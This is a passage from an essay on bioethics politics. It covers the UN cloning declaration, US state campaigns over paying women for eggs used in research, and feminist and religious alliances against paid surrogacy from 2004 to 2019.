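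The words "inasmuch as" weakened the ban too. Britain could say that research cloning is compatible with human dignity and that the Declaration's call for a ban therefore did not cover it. Negotiators often use such wording to get a text adopted, but here it did not produce a consensus.

Some of the votes were surprising. Spain had sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the Declaration after electing a Socialist government in 2004. Switzerland moved the other way, from sponsoring the Belgian text to supporting the Declaration. France, which had started the talks together with Germany, voted no, even though it had just made research cloning a crime at home. Germany voted yes, as its parliament would have wished, but the Declaration was not binding.

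### Whether the total ban cost the world a treaty

Supporters of a total ban can be faulted for blocking a narrower treaty, since all 191 UN members opposed reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed a treaty banning only that, but the United States, Spain and their allies would not accept it unless it also banned research cloning. After more than three years, there was no binding rule against either kind. Bernard Siegel, an American lobbyist for research cloning, called the outcome a triumph because the Declaration would do little to stop therapeutic cloning.

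Both supporters and opponents of a total ban helped prevent a treaty. In November 2003 the supporters may well have had the votes to start negotiations, but the states that wanted to protect research joined the Islamic countries to stop the vote. This probably made little difference. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and Britain and South Korea would not have felt bound by a majority's decision, so a total ban would have covered mainly countries that had no cloning laboratories.

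The narrow treaty would have had the same weakness. A rogue doctor could have moved to a country that had not ratified it, and even without the treaty, no cloned child is known to have been born. The greater loss was probably the precedent France and Germany had hoped for, in which governments would agree on one limit for human genetic technology before anyone crossed it.

The narrow treaty would not have legally licensed research cloning, although its opponents feared that it would. The Belgian draft left research to national legislation, so Germany could have kept its Embryo Protection Act and Costa Rica could have banned any form of cloning. Hüppe's objection is harder to answer. No change in the wording could resolve it, and anyone who believed that a cloned embryo is a person had good reason to refuse to sign.

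There was also a tactical worry, familiar from the fight in Congress, that once governments had banned the cloning everybody condemned, they might never reach the second stage of the Franco-German plan. But refusing the first stage did not bring the second any closer. Britain licensed research cloning during the talks, and laboratories in the United States could continue with private money. Wagenmann suspects that this suited the Bush administration, which could tell religious voters that it opposed all cloning without obstructing an industry.

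On the evidence, holding out prevented a modest but useful treaty and saved few embryos, if any. Belgium's draft would have done nothing for women who might supply eggs, and Costa Rica's would have protected them only in countries that ratified it. The Declaration left national and state governments to set the rules on paying these women and telling them about the risks.

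## Campaigns against paying women for eggs, 2004–2019

In November 2004, the month the United Nations gave up on a cloning treaty, Californians passed Proposition 71, which committed $3 billion of public money to stem cell research. It created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) to distribute the money and allowed it to fund research cloning. Opponents of cloning had lost the argument about embryos in the most populous American state, but the measure also prohibited CIRM from paying women for eggs beyond their expenses. Over the next fifteen years, campaigners on both sides of the abortion dispute defended that limit and tried to extend it to other laboratories.

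### Why research cloning needed so many eggs

Research cloning works because an egg can return the DNA of an adult cell to its embryonic state, though scientists did not fully understand how. MIT Technology Review's *The Egg Hunt Is On* (2006) explained that the stem cell lines then in use came from embryos that fertility clinics would have discarded. Cloning seemed to need fresh, unfertilised eggs, which the clinics did not have to spare, so women would have to supply them specifically for research.

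In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo Suk Hwang claimed to have produced eleven lines of cloned stem cells from very few eggs, which made the demand for eggs look like a small problem. Investigators found that he had invented the results. He had used more than 2,000 eggs, five times as many as he first reported, without producing a single line, and his team had not properly told the women about the risks. At a dozen eggs per woman, 2,000 eggs would take about 170 retrievals. The Center for Genetics and Society's *SB 1260 (Standards for Egg Retrieval for Stem Cell Research) Fact Sheet* warned that treatments matched to individual patients might need tens of thousands of eggs, or even millions.

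Some scientists doubted that the need for eggs was so great. Talking About Stem Cells' *Share Your Views About Donating Eggs For Stem Cell Research* summarises a public debate in Edinburgh, held while the British fertility regulator was consulting on the subject. Daniel Brison, who helped to direct a stem cell centre, said that stem cell research could use eggs and embryos left over from IVF. Another speaker said nobody had yet shown that cloning required fresh eggs. If they were right, halting egg collection would have done science little harm, although scientists trying to clone embryos in the United States clearly thought otherwise.

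### The known and unknown risks

In an ordinary menstrual cycle, ten or twenty follicles begin to grow, but usually only one releases an egg and the rest die off. An egg donor injects hormones that keep the others alive, so that a doctor can collect about a dozen eggs. She typically takes one drug for about a week to stop her from ovulating too early, then others to make the follicles grow, and finally hCG, which ripens the eggs. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body of fertility doctors, estimated that a donor spends 56 hours on the procedure, including counselling.

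CIRM asked the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, to assess the dangers. The institute's 2007 report, as summarised in the California Senate Committee on Health's *Bill Analysis* (2016), put the rate of serious ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome at 100 to 200 cases per 100,000 treatment cycles. The worst cases can involve blood clots or kidney failure. The risk to one woman is low, but collecting a million eggs would take more than 80,000 retrievals, and at that rate about 80 to 170 women would become seriously ill.

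Campaigners quoted higher figures. Donna Dickenson, who spoke against egg collection in Edinburgh, said the syndrome occurs in 0.5 to 5 percent of cases. In *First, Do No Harm*, an article for the US Catholic bishops' conference, Wills (2007) put moderate to severe reactions at 3 to 8 percent. These numbers do not necessarily contradict the Institute's, because they include milder illness that doctors can usually treat without admitting the woman to hospital.

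Wills also cited a medical review of 34 women who developed clots in their arteries after ovarian stimulation. Fifteen had strokes and two died. Nineteen of the 34 were pregnant when the clot formed, so most were probably fertility patients rather than donors. The review also included only women who had clots, so it cannot show how often such clots occur.

Much less was known about the long term, and no registry followed women after retrieval. The Institute found no evidence that fertility drugs raise the risk of breast cancer and no systematic evidence that they raise the risk of invasive ovarian cancer. It was more worried about uterine cancer but had too little data to reach a conclusion. Some cancers might also take longer to appear than the studies had lasted.

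Nearly all the data came from infertile patients, whereas donors are usually healthy, so the Institute thought the data might exaggerate the dangers to donors. But the data could understate the risk of hyperstimulation syndrome, because younger women are more prone to it and most donors are young. Judy Norsigian, the women's health advocate who had opposed research cloning in 2002, was most concerned about leuprolide (Lupron). Doctors often used the drug to suppress the ovaries before stimulation, although the Food and Drug Administration had never approved it for that purpose. Women had reported lasting joint pain and memory problems after taking it. These reports cannot prove that the drug was responsible, but they are a good reason to study it.

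In 2019, twelve years after the Institute's report, the Center for Genetics and Society said that new studies suggested short-term harms were much more common than recruiters had told women, and that data on cancer and infertility remained very limited. California legislators disagreed with the Center about payment that year, but still required researchers to tell donors that the long-term effects needed further study.

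### Two organisations with nearly the same demand

Norsigian helped found the Pro-Choice Alliance for Responsible Research, a coalition of reproductive health advocates, bioethicists and scholars. Soon after the vote on Proposition 71, the Alliance asked the California legislature to regulate egg retrieval. Its witnesses included Suzanne Parisian, a former chief medical officer of the Food and Drug Administration.

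The Alliance was not trying to stop stem cell research. In *Text of Fogel Statement* (California Stem Cell Report, 2007), the Alliance's coordinator, Susan Berke Fogel, criticised the Institute of Medicine for recommending long-term safety studies while accepting that scientists needed thousands of eggs immediately. She wanted scientists to gather the safety data first. Meanwhile, they could use leftover IVF embryos or stem cells from amniotic fluid, or attempt cloning with eggs that had failed to fertilise in a clinic, a suggestion incompatible with the belief that a cloned embryo is a person.

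Norsigian also began her 2006 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Judy Norsigian*, by saying that she supported most embryonic stem cell research and disagreed with President Bush. She asked for a moratorium on research cloning until better safety data were available. She called this Canada's policy, although Canada had made such cloning a crime. If the research went ahead, she wanted scientists to obtain eggs without hormones and to take none from their relatives or colleagues. She also opposed patents on the results and paying women more than their direct expenses.

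On March 8, 2006, International Women's Day, another group, Hands Off Our Ovaries, launched with a similar demand but a different membership. It described itself as a coalition of pro-choice and pro-life women. Its founders included the pro-choice sociologist Diane Beeson and Jennifer Lahl, whose Center for Bioethics and Culture also campaigned against surrogacy. The group's launch press release, *International Women's Day* (2006), also quotes Josephine Quintavalle, a British opponent of abortion who ran Comment on Reproductive Ethics, and two Italian feminists who had just published a book against the "technorape" of the female body.

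Women who disagreed about abortion ran this campaign together, with a shared name, website and text. Neither the churches and feminists who supported Mary Beth Whitehead nor the left and right opponents of cloning in Congress had worked together that closely. The alliance was possible because the text made a narrow demand. According to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Chicks Protect Their Eggs* (2006), the group asked for a moratorium on extracting eggs for research until there was enough information for women to give proper consent. Members did not have to agree about embryos, and *Hands Off Our Ovaries* (2006), an endorsement in the conservative religious magazine First Things, noted that the moratorium would not affect fertility treatment.

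Lahl herself wanted much more. She told Dolgin (2009), in *NY to pay for eggs for research*, that she objected to paying women to undergo ovarian stimulation for any purpose, including reproduction. Beeson, by contrast, supported stem cell therapy. She said in Edinburgh that consent was a sham without better data, and she welcomed milder forms of IVF that use fewer hormones. Good studies showing that retrieval was safe would have answered Beeson's main objection, but the coalition's anti-abortion members would still have opposed cloning. Because those studies did not exist, the coalition's members did not have to confront this difference.

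Like the 2002 letter to the Senate, the proposal did not say who would decide when the information was sufficient. But clinics went on retrieving eggs from paid fertility donors, so doctors could have collected the evidence by following those women for years, without asking anyone to donate for research.

BioEdge's *Hands Off Our Ovaries* reported that Matthew Syed, a columnist for the London *Times*, accused the coalition of undermining public confidence in science. His criticism was unfair to the coalition's main claim, since the Institute of Medicine acknowledged the following year how little was known about the long-term effects of egg retrieval. It was fairer to the rhetoric, as when *First Things* told readers that retrieval could leave women sterile or dead without saying how rarely this happened.

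The campaign had little success abroad. Lahl worked with women's groups in Australia, where Parliament was about to vote on lifting its ban on research cloning, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Clone threat to women* (2006). Parliament lifted the ban that December. In Britain, the regulator decided in 2007 to let women donate eggs for research, and to let researchers cover part of the cost of IVF for patients who gave up some of their eggs. Dickenson had called this second arrangement "egg barter". Quintavalle protested, according to Catholic Online, that it was in a patient's interest to take as few drugs and have as few eggs removed as possible.

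By 2015 the campaign had lapsed. Lahl called on supporters to revive it in response to a new technique for making embryos with DNA from three people, which again required donated eggs. She repeated that there were still no long-term safety studies of young donors.

### The Missouri brochure

Abortion opponents used the Pro-Choice Alliance's arguments even though the group kept its distance from them. In 2006, Missouri voters were considering Amendment 2, which would protect embryonic stem cell research, including research cloning, in the state constitution. Focus on the Family, a large evangelical organisation opposed to abortion and same-sex unions, published a brochure called "Women's Voices Against Cloning" that reprinted statements by progressive women's health advocates about the risks of egg retrieval.

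Jesudason and Norsigian (2006) objected in *Groups' focus is safety of egg donors*, published in the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* on August 12. Sujatha Jesudason worked for the Center for Genetics and Society. The two women wrote that they had been dismayed to see the statements in the brochure of Focus on the Family, whose values were "diametrically opposed to ours". They supported most embryonic stem cell research if there were safeguards, whereas Focus on the Family opposed any that destroyed embryos.

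They complained that the brochure took their words out of context, though they did not say the organisation had invented them. They had raised concerns about eggs to make a kind of research safer, and the brochure used those concerns to argue against the research itself. Something similar had happened to Norsigian in 2002, when Dave Weldon quoted her in the Senate in support of a total ban. Advocates cannot control who quotes their warnings, and their only real protection is to state their own conclusions so often that readers know them. Norsigian, for example, began her congressional testimony by stating her support for stem cell research.

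The Catholic bishops' conference is an example of what worried Norsigian. Wills endorsed the campaign for a moratorium in 2007, after Lahl and other opponents of the egg trade had briefed members of Congress. But Wills's article began with contraception, which she described as an earlier case of doctors giving healthy women dangerous hormones. Norsigian's book, *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, had taught a generation of women how to use contraceptives.

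The egg argument reached a much larger audience in October, when opponents of Amendment 2 ran a television advertisement during the World Series. The actress Patricia Heaton, a spokeswoman for Feminists for Life, said that "low-income women will be seduced by big checks" and that the amendment would give fertility clinics a constitutional right to pay women for eggs. The amendment prohibited buying eggs for stem cell research. It exempted fertility clinics' payments to donors, but those payments were already legal.

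Lahl told *National Review* that she thought the egg issue would make a difference this time. The amendment passed in November with about 51 percent of the vote. Given the narrow margin, the argument may have moved some voters, but there is no good way to separate its effect from that of the religious and moral objections.

### California's limit on payment

California reached a more lasting agreement. Senator Deborah Ortiz, a Sacramento Democrat, had written the 2002 law that made California the first state to authorise embryonic stem cell research. She wanted to extend CIRM's rule against payment to privately funded laboratories. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed her first bill in 2005. In 2006 she tried again with SB 1260, which George Runner, a Republican from Lancaster, co-authored.

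The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1260* (2006) banned buying or selling eggs or embryos for medical research and allowed payment only for the woman's direct expenses. Researchers had to give her a plain-language written summary of the risks, screen her beforehand, examine her afterwards and cover any medical care she needed as a result. The doctor who removed the eggs could have no financial interest in the research. The bill also barred members of the research team and their immediate families from donating, apparently in response to the Hwang scandal.

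The Center for Genetics and Society, the Pro-Choice Alliance and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates all supported the bill. Planned Parenthood had stayed out of the cloning fight in Congress, but SB 1260 left cloning legal and did not address the status of an embryo. The legislature justified the ban on payment by citing the potential for "exploitation of the reproductive capabilities of women for commercial gain". Conservatives could support this wording, as could feminists who wanted cloning research to continue. The Senate gave final approval by 34 votes to 1, according to California Stem Cell Report's *Ortiz' Legislation to Protect Egg Donors Goes to Governor* (2006), and Schwarzenegger signed the bill in September.

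The main opponent was ASRM. California Healthline's *Bill Would Limit Payments for Egg Donation* reports that it favoured paying women $5,000 whether their eggs went to researchers or to fertility clinics. The Center replied that such sums would tempt poor women to ignore the risks. It also rejected a comparison with paid sperm donors, arguing that giving eggs is more like giving an organ because it is risky and doesn't benefit the donor. Federal law prohibits payment for organs.

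### New York decides to pay

Researchers soon found that few women would undergo egg retrieval without payment. Kevin Eggan of Harvard spent two years and $100,000 on advertising and got one donor. Advanced Cell Technology, which had announced a cloned embryo in 2001, had paid donors $4,000. After a new Massachusetts law limited it to reimbursing expenses, all the women who had recently contacted the company dropped out when they learned how long donating would take.

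On June 11, 2009, the Empire State Stem Cell Board, which distributed $600 million of state money, voted to let scientists use its grants to compensate egg donors. New York was the first state to allow this. Payments could reach $10,000, the upper limit in ASRM's guidelines for fertility donors. David Hohn, who helped lead the board's ethics committee, told American Medical News (2009) that extremely few women donated in places that reimbursed only direct expenses.

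New York already let couples pay women for eggs, and the board thought that donating to research arguably did society more good than donating for private reproduction. It therefore saw no reason to allow payment for reproductive donations but not for research donations. Ronald Green, the Dartmouth ethicist who had criticized Rifkin's signers in 2002, called it sexist to pay men for sperm but not women for eggs. He served without pay on an ethics board at Advanced Cell Technology.

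Kathleen Gallagher of the New York State Catholic Conference replied that the board had practically admitted that the money was an inducement. "It's almost surreal," she said in the National Catholic Register's *Egging Donors On*, that people would trade the life-giving substance of a woman's body like a commodity. She was right about the inducement, since the board had decided to pay because women would not come forward without money. But an employer who raises wages to fill a dangerous job also offers an inducement, so Gallagher still needed to argue that eggs should not be for sale.

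Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected on other grounds. He said that donor eggs regularly help women to have babies, while research cloning would probably never work, so donating for research carried the same risk for a much less certain benefit. His objection to the board's comparison between research and private reproduction is reasonable, but it would no longer hold if cloning succeeded.

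New York's 1992 ban on paying surrogates was still in force when the board voted. A woman in the state could therefore receive $10,000 of public money for supplying eggs to a laboratory but could not accept a fee for carrying a child.

### Attempts to lift California's limit

In 2013 the California legislature passed AB 926, a bill by Susan Bonilla, a Democrat from Concord, to allow payment for eggs used in research. It passed 54 to 20 in the Assembly and 24 to 9 in the Senate, so some legislators had clearly changed their minds since 2006. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who chaired the state's advisory committee on stem cell research, gave one explanation in Capitol Weekly's *Brown's action on female eggs bill raises questions*. In 2007 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka had shown how to turn ordinary human cells into something like embryonic stem cells without using eggs. After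 that, few people expected cloning to require thousands of eggs. Supporters of payment now talked mainly about fertility research, which needed far fewer donors.

The Center for Genetics and Society and Lahl's organisation both opposed the bill, and Lahl testified against it in Sacramento. Governor Jerry Brown, a Democrat who had trained to be a Jesuit priest, vetoed it on August 13. "Not everything in life is for sale nor should it be," he wrote, in words close to those of the New Jersey court in the Baby M case. The Associated Press (2013) reported that he also cited safety, saying the long-term risks were unknown and that offering thousands of dollars made the problem worse. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Gov Brown Does Right Thing for CA Women* (2013) praised him the next day.

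Brown's first reason would have justified banning all egg sales, and his second applied equally to fertility donors. Yet his veto did not affect fertility clinics or the women who sold eggs to their patients. Bonilla called this a glaring inconsistency. Diane Tober of the Center for Genetics and Society, who had opposed the bill, conceded that the questions about consent were the same whether women provided eggs for research or for fertility treatment. She wanted a registry of egg providers.

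Autumn Burke, a Democrat from the Los Angeles area, took up the cause in 2016 with AB 2531, sponsored by ASRM. The Assembly passed it 65 to 3. *The Human Egg Business* (Jensen 2016) reported that Ortiz, who had left the legislature ten years earlier, wrote a newspaper article opposing the bill, partly because information on long-term health effects was still limited. The bill did not become law.

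Burke succeeded in 2019, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 922 on October 13. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 922* (2019) allowed payment only until January 1, 2024, and restored the 2006 limit from that date. Many people understood the law as a repeal of the limit, and its findings state that it "repeals the ban on compensation". FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* shows the limit in force at the beginning of 2026.

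During the exception, an ethics committee set the amount, and researchers paid the woman for her time, discomfort and inconvenience rather than for her eggs. She received the money even if the doctor retrieved none. California's law would therefore have passed the test that the Sterns' contract failed in the Baby M case. A critic of commodification might still object that the researchers wanted the woman's time only because they wanted her eggs, but could not say that the payment depended on retrieving eggs.

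Seventeen organisations joined the Center for Genetics and Society in opposing AB 922, including groups working on reproductive justice, gay rights and disability. They disputed ASRM's claim that egg donors deserved the same pay as other research volunteers. According to the Center, donors are different because scientists are not studying them and only want material from their bodies. That distinction is real, but it does not settle whether donors should be paid, since healthy volunteers in early drug trials also take risks for money and get no medical benefit. Their stronger argument was that safety data were missing, and the law tried to supply them by ordering research programmes to report donors' incomes, payments and complications to the state.

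### Why fertility eggs stayed on sale

California never barred couples from buying eggs to have a child between 2004 and 2019. The Senate committee's 2016 analysis cites a 2010 study of advertisements on college campuses, in which recruiters offered an average of about $9,000 and as much as $50,000. Nearly half the advertisements offered more than ASRM recommended. ASRM's guidelines, which were voluntary, also told clinics not to base the price on a donor's ethnicity or other personal traits.

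Norsigian defended treating the two uses differently by telling Congress that egg retrieval for IVF gives the woman or someone else a 10 to 40 percent chance of having a baby, whereas the benefits of cloning research were far more doubtful. This argument works well for a patient using her own eggs but is weaker for a paid donor, who takes the same drugs and gets no child in either case. The baby benefits the buyers, and if benefits to others count, New York's board could reply that a successful diabetes treatment would help many more people.

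ASRM's influence better explains the law. In a 2009 letter that CIRM (2009) circulated to its ethics working group, ASRM wrote that it had worked on SB 1260 to make sure the prohibition "would not interfere with donors for infertility treatment". The bill's first finding stated that it should not affect any other form of medical care. Legislators who banned egg sales to clinics would have had to face the thousands of patients who already depended on donor eggs. Because cloning laboratories had no patients yet in 2006, a ban on selling them eggs deprived hardly anyone of anything.

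The alliance's own politics also favored leaving fertility eggs out of the bill. Lahl objected to the fertility trade and the Catholic Church forbade it, but Darnovsky reassured readers of *California Enacts Law to Reduce Risks to Women Who Provide Eggs* that SB 1260 did not affect it. A bill that covered fertility eggs would have set its feminist supporters against infertile women and would probably have lost Planned Parenthood's support. Hands Off Our Ovaries also left fertility treatment out of its demands.

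The exemption gave opponents of the research limit their best argument and made the limit harder to enforce. Some couples who had finished treatment wanted to give scientists their leftover embryos, including those made with bought eggs. In 2009 CIRM considered allowing this more freely. ASRM supported the change, arguing that the couple had paid the donor in order to have a child, so the payment could not have induced her to take part in research.

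Darnovsky and Fogel objected in a joint letter. They feared that a doctor who knew in advance that researchers wanted the surplus embryos would have a conflict of interest and might put the donor at greater risk. CIRM's existing rule addressed this concern by accepting such embryos only when the decision to donate came afterwards. But AB 922 later required ethics committees to disregard what a couple had paid for eggs for fertility treatment, provided that the decision to donate came after the treatment had been planned and nobody paid for the donation itself.

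## Why US states legalised paid surrogacy despite the alliance, 2004–2025

While Californians were arguing about eggs for research, legislators in other states were becoming less wary of surrogacy. In 2004 the Illinois House passed the Gestational Surrogacy Act 113–0, and the Senate passed it 53–0. Under the Act, people who hire a gestational surrogate become the child's legal parents at birth, and the surrogate has no parental rights. She must have given birth before, the intended parents must have a medical need for a surrogate, and at least one of them must supply the egg or sperm. They register the arrangement before the birth and do not have to go to court.

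Twelve years earlier New York's senators had voted unanimously for a ban. Scott looked for opponents of the Illinois bill and found almost none. Nidhi Desai, a lawyer who helped draft it, told her that no women's group had spoken against it.

### Why the hostility had faded

Part of Scott's explanation is a change in technique. Mary Beth Whitehead was the genetic mother of the child she bore, but by 2009 about 95 percent of surrogates were carrying embryos made from other women's eggs. The legal turning point was *Johnson v. Calvert*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1993. Anna Johnson had carried an embryo made from the Calverts' egg and sperm, then claimed the child. The judges accepted that both women had evidence of motherhood under state law, one from giving birth and the other from genetics. They ruled against Johnson after considering who was meant to be the mother under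 the contract.

Brokers and intended parents soon preferred gestational surrogacy, which was legally safer. Barbara Currie, who sponsored the Illinois Act, told the House that a woman who had supplied the egg must be free to change her mind, but that a gestational surrogate "has no biological connection to the child". Pregnancy is itself a biological connection, and Scott, who supports regulated surrogacy, is troubled by the implication that it counts for little without a genetic tie. The opponents had always relied on the bond that forms during pregnancy. That argument applied equally whoever supplied the egg, but it persuaded fewer people once the surrogate was no longer giving up a genetic child.

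Scott also describes the Baby M years as a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the danger and sustained by journalists, politicians and campaigners. Such alarms fade, and this one did as most surrogates handed over the babies without a dispute. Nobody managed to revive the campaign even in 1995, when a father murdered his baby soon after the surrogate gave the child up. This explains why the public lost interest, but it does not address the objections of the bishops or Elizabeth Anderson, which never depended on how often surrogacy ended in court. Scott concedes that nobody can measure whether surrogacy changes how people value children.

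Finally, infertile couples and the lawyers who served them had organised to lobby, while women's groups and civil liberties groups had dropped out. Scott thinks the women's and civil liberties groups probably left because of abortion. Abortion opponents had begun to argue that women are pressured into abortions and later regret them, and the US Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument about regret in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007). Feminists had said much the same about surrogates, and Harold Cassidy, Whitehead's lawyer, was now saying it about abortion.

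She admits finding little direct evidence for this. Feminists were already absent in Illinois three years before the *Carhart* decision, although abortion opponents had used the argument earlier. It may matter as much that many feminists had joined the campaign out of sympathy for Whitehead, and that no later surrogate became as famous.

### A nurse and a feminist

Feminists returned to the campaign largely through one friendship. Jennifer Lahl testified to the Kansas Senate that she had nursed critically ill children for more than twenty years and had taken a master's degree in bioethics in 2000 (Lahl 2013). As president of the Center for Bioethics and Culture, she spread her message mainly through documentary films. In 2011 she showed *Eggsploitation*, about women who sell their eggs, at Harvard Law School.

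Kathleen Sloan, a board member of the National Organization for Women (NOW), was in the audience. She later described the evening in Public Discourse, an online journal published by a conservative institute. People she took to be from the fertility industry accused Lahl of having a hidden anti-abortion agenda. Sloan stood up, said she was on NOW's board and strongly pro-choice, and said she agreed with everything in the film. For the next several years the two women travelled the country together to testify, lobby and show films, and both worked on *Breeders: A Subclass of Women?*, a 2014 documentary about surrogates.

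Lahl could answer suspicions about her motives by bringing Sloan along. Sloan gained an organisation and a ready audience among Catholics, but she was still trying to persuade other feminists. National Catholic Register's *Broad Coalition Pushes Back Against Surrogacy Legislation* reports that she lobbied both feminists and state legislators.

### Bills stopped in Minnesota, New Jersey and Louisiana

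In 2008 Minnesota's legislature passed a bill modelled on the Illinois Act by almost two to one. The Catholic Church, the Minnesota Family Council and several anti-abortion groups opposed it, and Scott found no sign that any women's organisation took part. Governor Tim Pawlenty, a Republican, vetoed the bill, writing that it did not protect the surrogate well enough and that she needed the right to make her own medical decisions and to refuse a request to abort.

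Minnesota legislators considered surrogacy again in 2014. Senator Ron Latz, a Democrat, proposed detailed regulation, and a shorter House bill would have let judges consider surrogacy contracts in custody cases. This time the Minnesota Catholic Conference, which lobbies for the state's bishops, worked with Sloan. Neither bill became law, and America, a Jesuit magazine, cited the partnership as proof that church leaders could work with people who disagreed with them on other matters. Jason Adkins, the Conference's director, said that "women should not be for rent, and children should not be for sale". That argument was compatible with Sloan's position, but Adkins also argued that nobody has a right to a child, as the Vatican had in 1987.

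Two years later the Conference persuaded legislators to set up a commission to study surrogacy. By then it was campaigning as part of Minnesotans for Surrogacy Awareness, whose partners included Sloan, Lahl's center and the Minnesota Family Council, according to The Catholic Spirit's *After MCC push, surrogacy commission begins work on issue* (2016). In 2008 the Family Council had attacked the bill for promoting households headed by same-sex parents, while Sloan supported same-sex marriage. They could campaign together because they all wanted to slow the legislature down.

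Stopping these bills did not end paid surrogacy in Minnesota, which had never prohibited it, as the local news site Froggyweb noted when the subject came up again in 2024. Each time the alliance blocked a bill, brokers could go on paying surrogates, and the state still had no rules about lawyers, insurance or who decides on an abortion. Latz had warned in 2014 that delay would expose more people to abuse. He was right about this, and critics who cared mainly about exploitation should have found it hard to prefer the existing law to his bill.

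The Catholic Conference seems to have accepted some of this reasoning. In 2019 it promoted a bill to regulate surrogacy. A leaflet, *The Surrogacy Abuse Prevention Act*, presented the bill as a way to prevent exploitation and the commodification of children. When the Minnesota House voted for a more permissive bill in April 2024, the Conference and the Family Council backed three amendments that would have limited surrogacy without banning it, Patriot News reported. The House bill did not become law that year.

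In New Jersey, the state of the Baby M case, the outcome depended on the governor. Chris Christie, a Republican, vetoed a bill to authorise gestational surrogacy in August 2012. He wrote that it would bring a "profound change in the traditional beginnings of the family" and that legislators had not studied the questions enough. He did not mention exploitation in the passage that The American Interest quotes. He vetoed a similar bill in 2015. In 2018 his successor, the Democrat Phil Murphy, signed the New Jersey Gestational Carrier Agreement Act. It lets intended parents pay the surrogate's medical, legal and reasonable living expenses, which is more than the costs of the pregnancy, but does not provide for a fee as such.

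Bobby Jindal, Louisiana's Catholic Republican governor, vetoed surrogacy bills in 2013 and 2014, writing about the beginnings of the family in terms close to Christie's. The alliance therefore won several of its best-known victories through Republican governors who gave mostly conservative reasons. But a veto stopped only one bill, and its sponsors could try again under the next governor.

### Stop Surrogacy Now

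On May 11, 2015, Lahl, Sloan and their allies launched the international campaign Stop Surrogacy Now. Its first supporters included 16 organisations and more than 100 people from 18 countries, according to the Center for Bioethics and Culture's *We are Part of A Worldwide Coalition to End Surrogacy* (2015).

Feminists and religious conservatives in the campaign signed the same text, in a single list headed by Sloan and Phyllis Chesler. Janice Raymond, Maria Mies and Renate Klein of the feminist network FINRRAGE signed, along with the Swedish writer Kajsa Ekis Ekman and two representatives of a French coalition for abortion rights. The religious and conservative signers included Helen Alvaré, a law professor who had been the American bishops' spokeswoman on abortion; the Baptist ethicist C. Ben Mitchell; the Catholic theologian Charles Camosy; and David Alton, a British peer who campaigns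 against abortion. Three former surrogates and a woman born through surrogacy also signed, as did the European Women's Lobby, a federation of women's groups, and a lesbian association from Strasbourg.

The signers agreed that surrogacy violates the human rights of women and children. They objected to poor women selling to the rich without properly informed consent, to the medical risks for surrogates and babies, and to breaking the bond that forms in pregnancy. They called commercial surrogacy indistinguishable from buying and selling children. They also rejected unpaid surrogacy, because a practice that exposes women and children to such risks "must be banned" even without payment. They were therefore abolitionists, and they asked for more than Rifkin's coalition had in the 1980s.

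Stop Surrogacy Now's statement left out marriage, abortion, God and the status of the embryo. One English version, which the campaign submitted to a Dutch government consultation, adds that nobody has a right to a child, "whether they are heterosexual, homosexual, or single-by-choice". That sentence treats everyone alike, and Klein said something similar at the launch. But the group behind it included opponents of same-sex parenting, so a gay reader could easily take it as aimed at him. The sentence does not appear in the version that the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2016) sent to the governor of Louisiana.

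That letter asked Louisiana's governor, John Bel Edwards, an anti-abortion Democrat, to veto a bill that prohibited payment and allowed surrogacy only for married couples using their own eggs and sperm, but he signed it. Margaret Jane Radin's distinction between gifts and sales would have supported such a law, and many conservatives liked it because it kept surrogacy within marriage. Abolitionists still had to oppose it because they wanted to end all surrogacy. The campaign lost to a compromise that appealed to many of the people whose support it needed, even in one of the most religious states in the country.

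### New York, 2019

New York's 1992 ban on paid surrogacy was one of the last remaining. Amy Paulin, an Assembly member from Westchester who had experienced infertility, had been trying to lift it since 2010, according to News 12 Brooklyn's *Families celebrate after New York legalizes paid surrogacy after 28 years*. Her ally in the state Senate was Brad Hoylman, a gay Democrat from Manhattan whose two daughters had been born through surrogacy. He had gone to California because paying a surrogate was illegal in New York. In 2018 the gay-rights group Family Equality formed a coalition to press for Paulin and Hoylman's bill, the Child-Parent Security Act. Democrats won control of the Senate that November, and Governor Andrew Cuomo, whose father had campaigned for the ban, began to back repeal.

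Cuomo wrote a newspaper article supporting the bill with Andy Cohen, a television host who had become a father through a Californian surrogate. According to The Hill's *Bravo’s Andy Cohen joins Cuomo in push*, they reminded readers that New York had passed a law protecting abortion earlier that year. They presented paid surrogacy as the next step for both women's choice and gay equality.

Gloria Steinem, who had joined Rifkin's brief in the Baby M case, disagreed. In *Gloria Steinem Calls to Not Legalize Commercial Surrogacy* (2019), she argued that the bill would turn women in need into "commercialized vessels for rent". She did not object to unpaid surrogacy, which was already legal in the state. Her most specific complaints were about safeguards. The bill required intended parents to have lived in New York for only ninety days, and waived this requirement if the child was born there. Nobody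 would check the parents' background as an adoption agency would, and the bill contained no warning to surrogates and egg donors about medical risks.

Steinem also cited the report in which the state's Task Force on Life and the Law had recommended a ban. She did not mention that in 2017 a majority of the Task Force had recommended legalising and regulating paid gestational surrogacy instead. This change of position weakened her appeal to the Task Force's authority, though it did not prove her wrong.

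She published the letter in June, and Lahl's center put it on its website. Steinem also signed a letter to Cuomo with religious leaders and the playwright Eve Ensler, according to the Washington Examiner's *Where Gloria Steinem and conservatives can agree*. In 1987 no church body had joined a brief with a well-known feminist. The signers of the 2019 letter objected that the bill ranked the surrogate's attachment and rights below those of whoever was paying for "the reproductive exploitation of her body", according to WORLD's *Unlikely allies give New York women a boost*. The state's Catholic Conference also campaigned against the bill, and its spokesman told Catholic News Agency that secular feminists and Catholics agreed on this subject.

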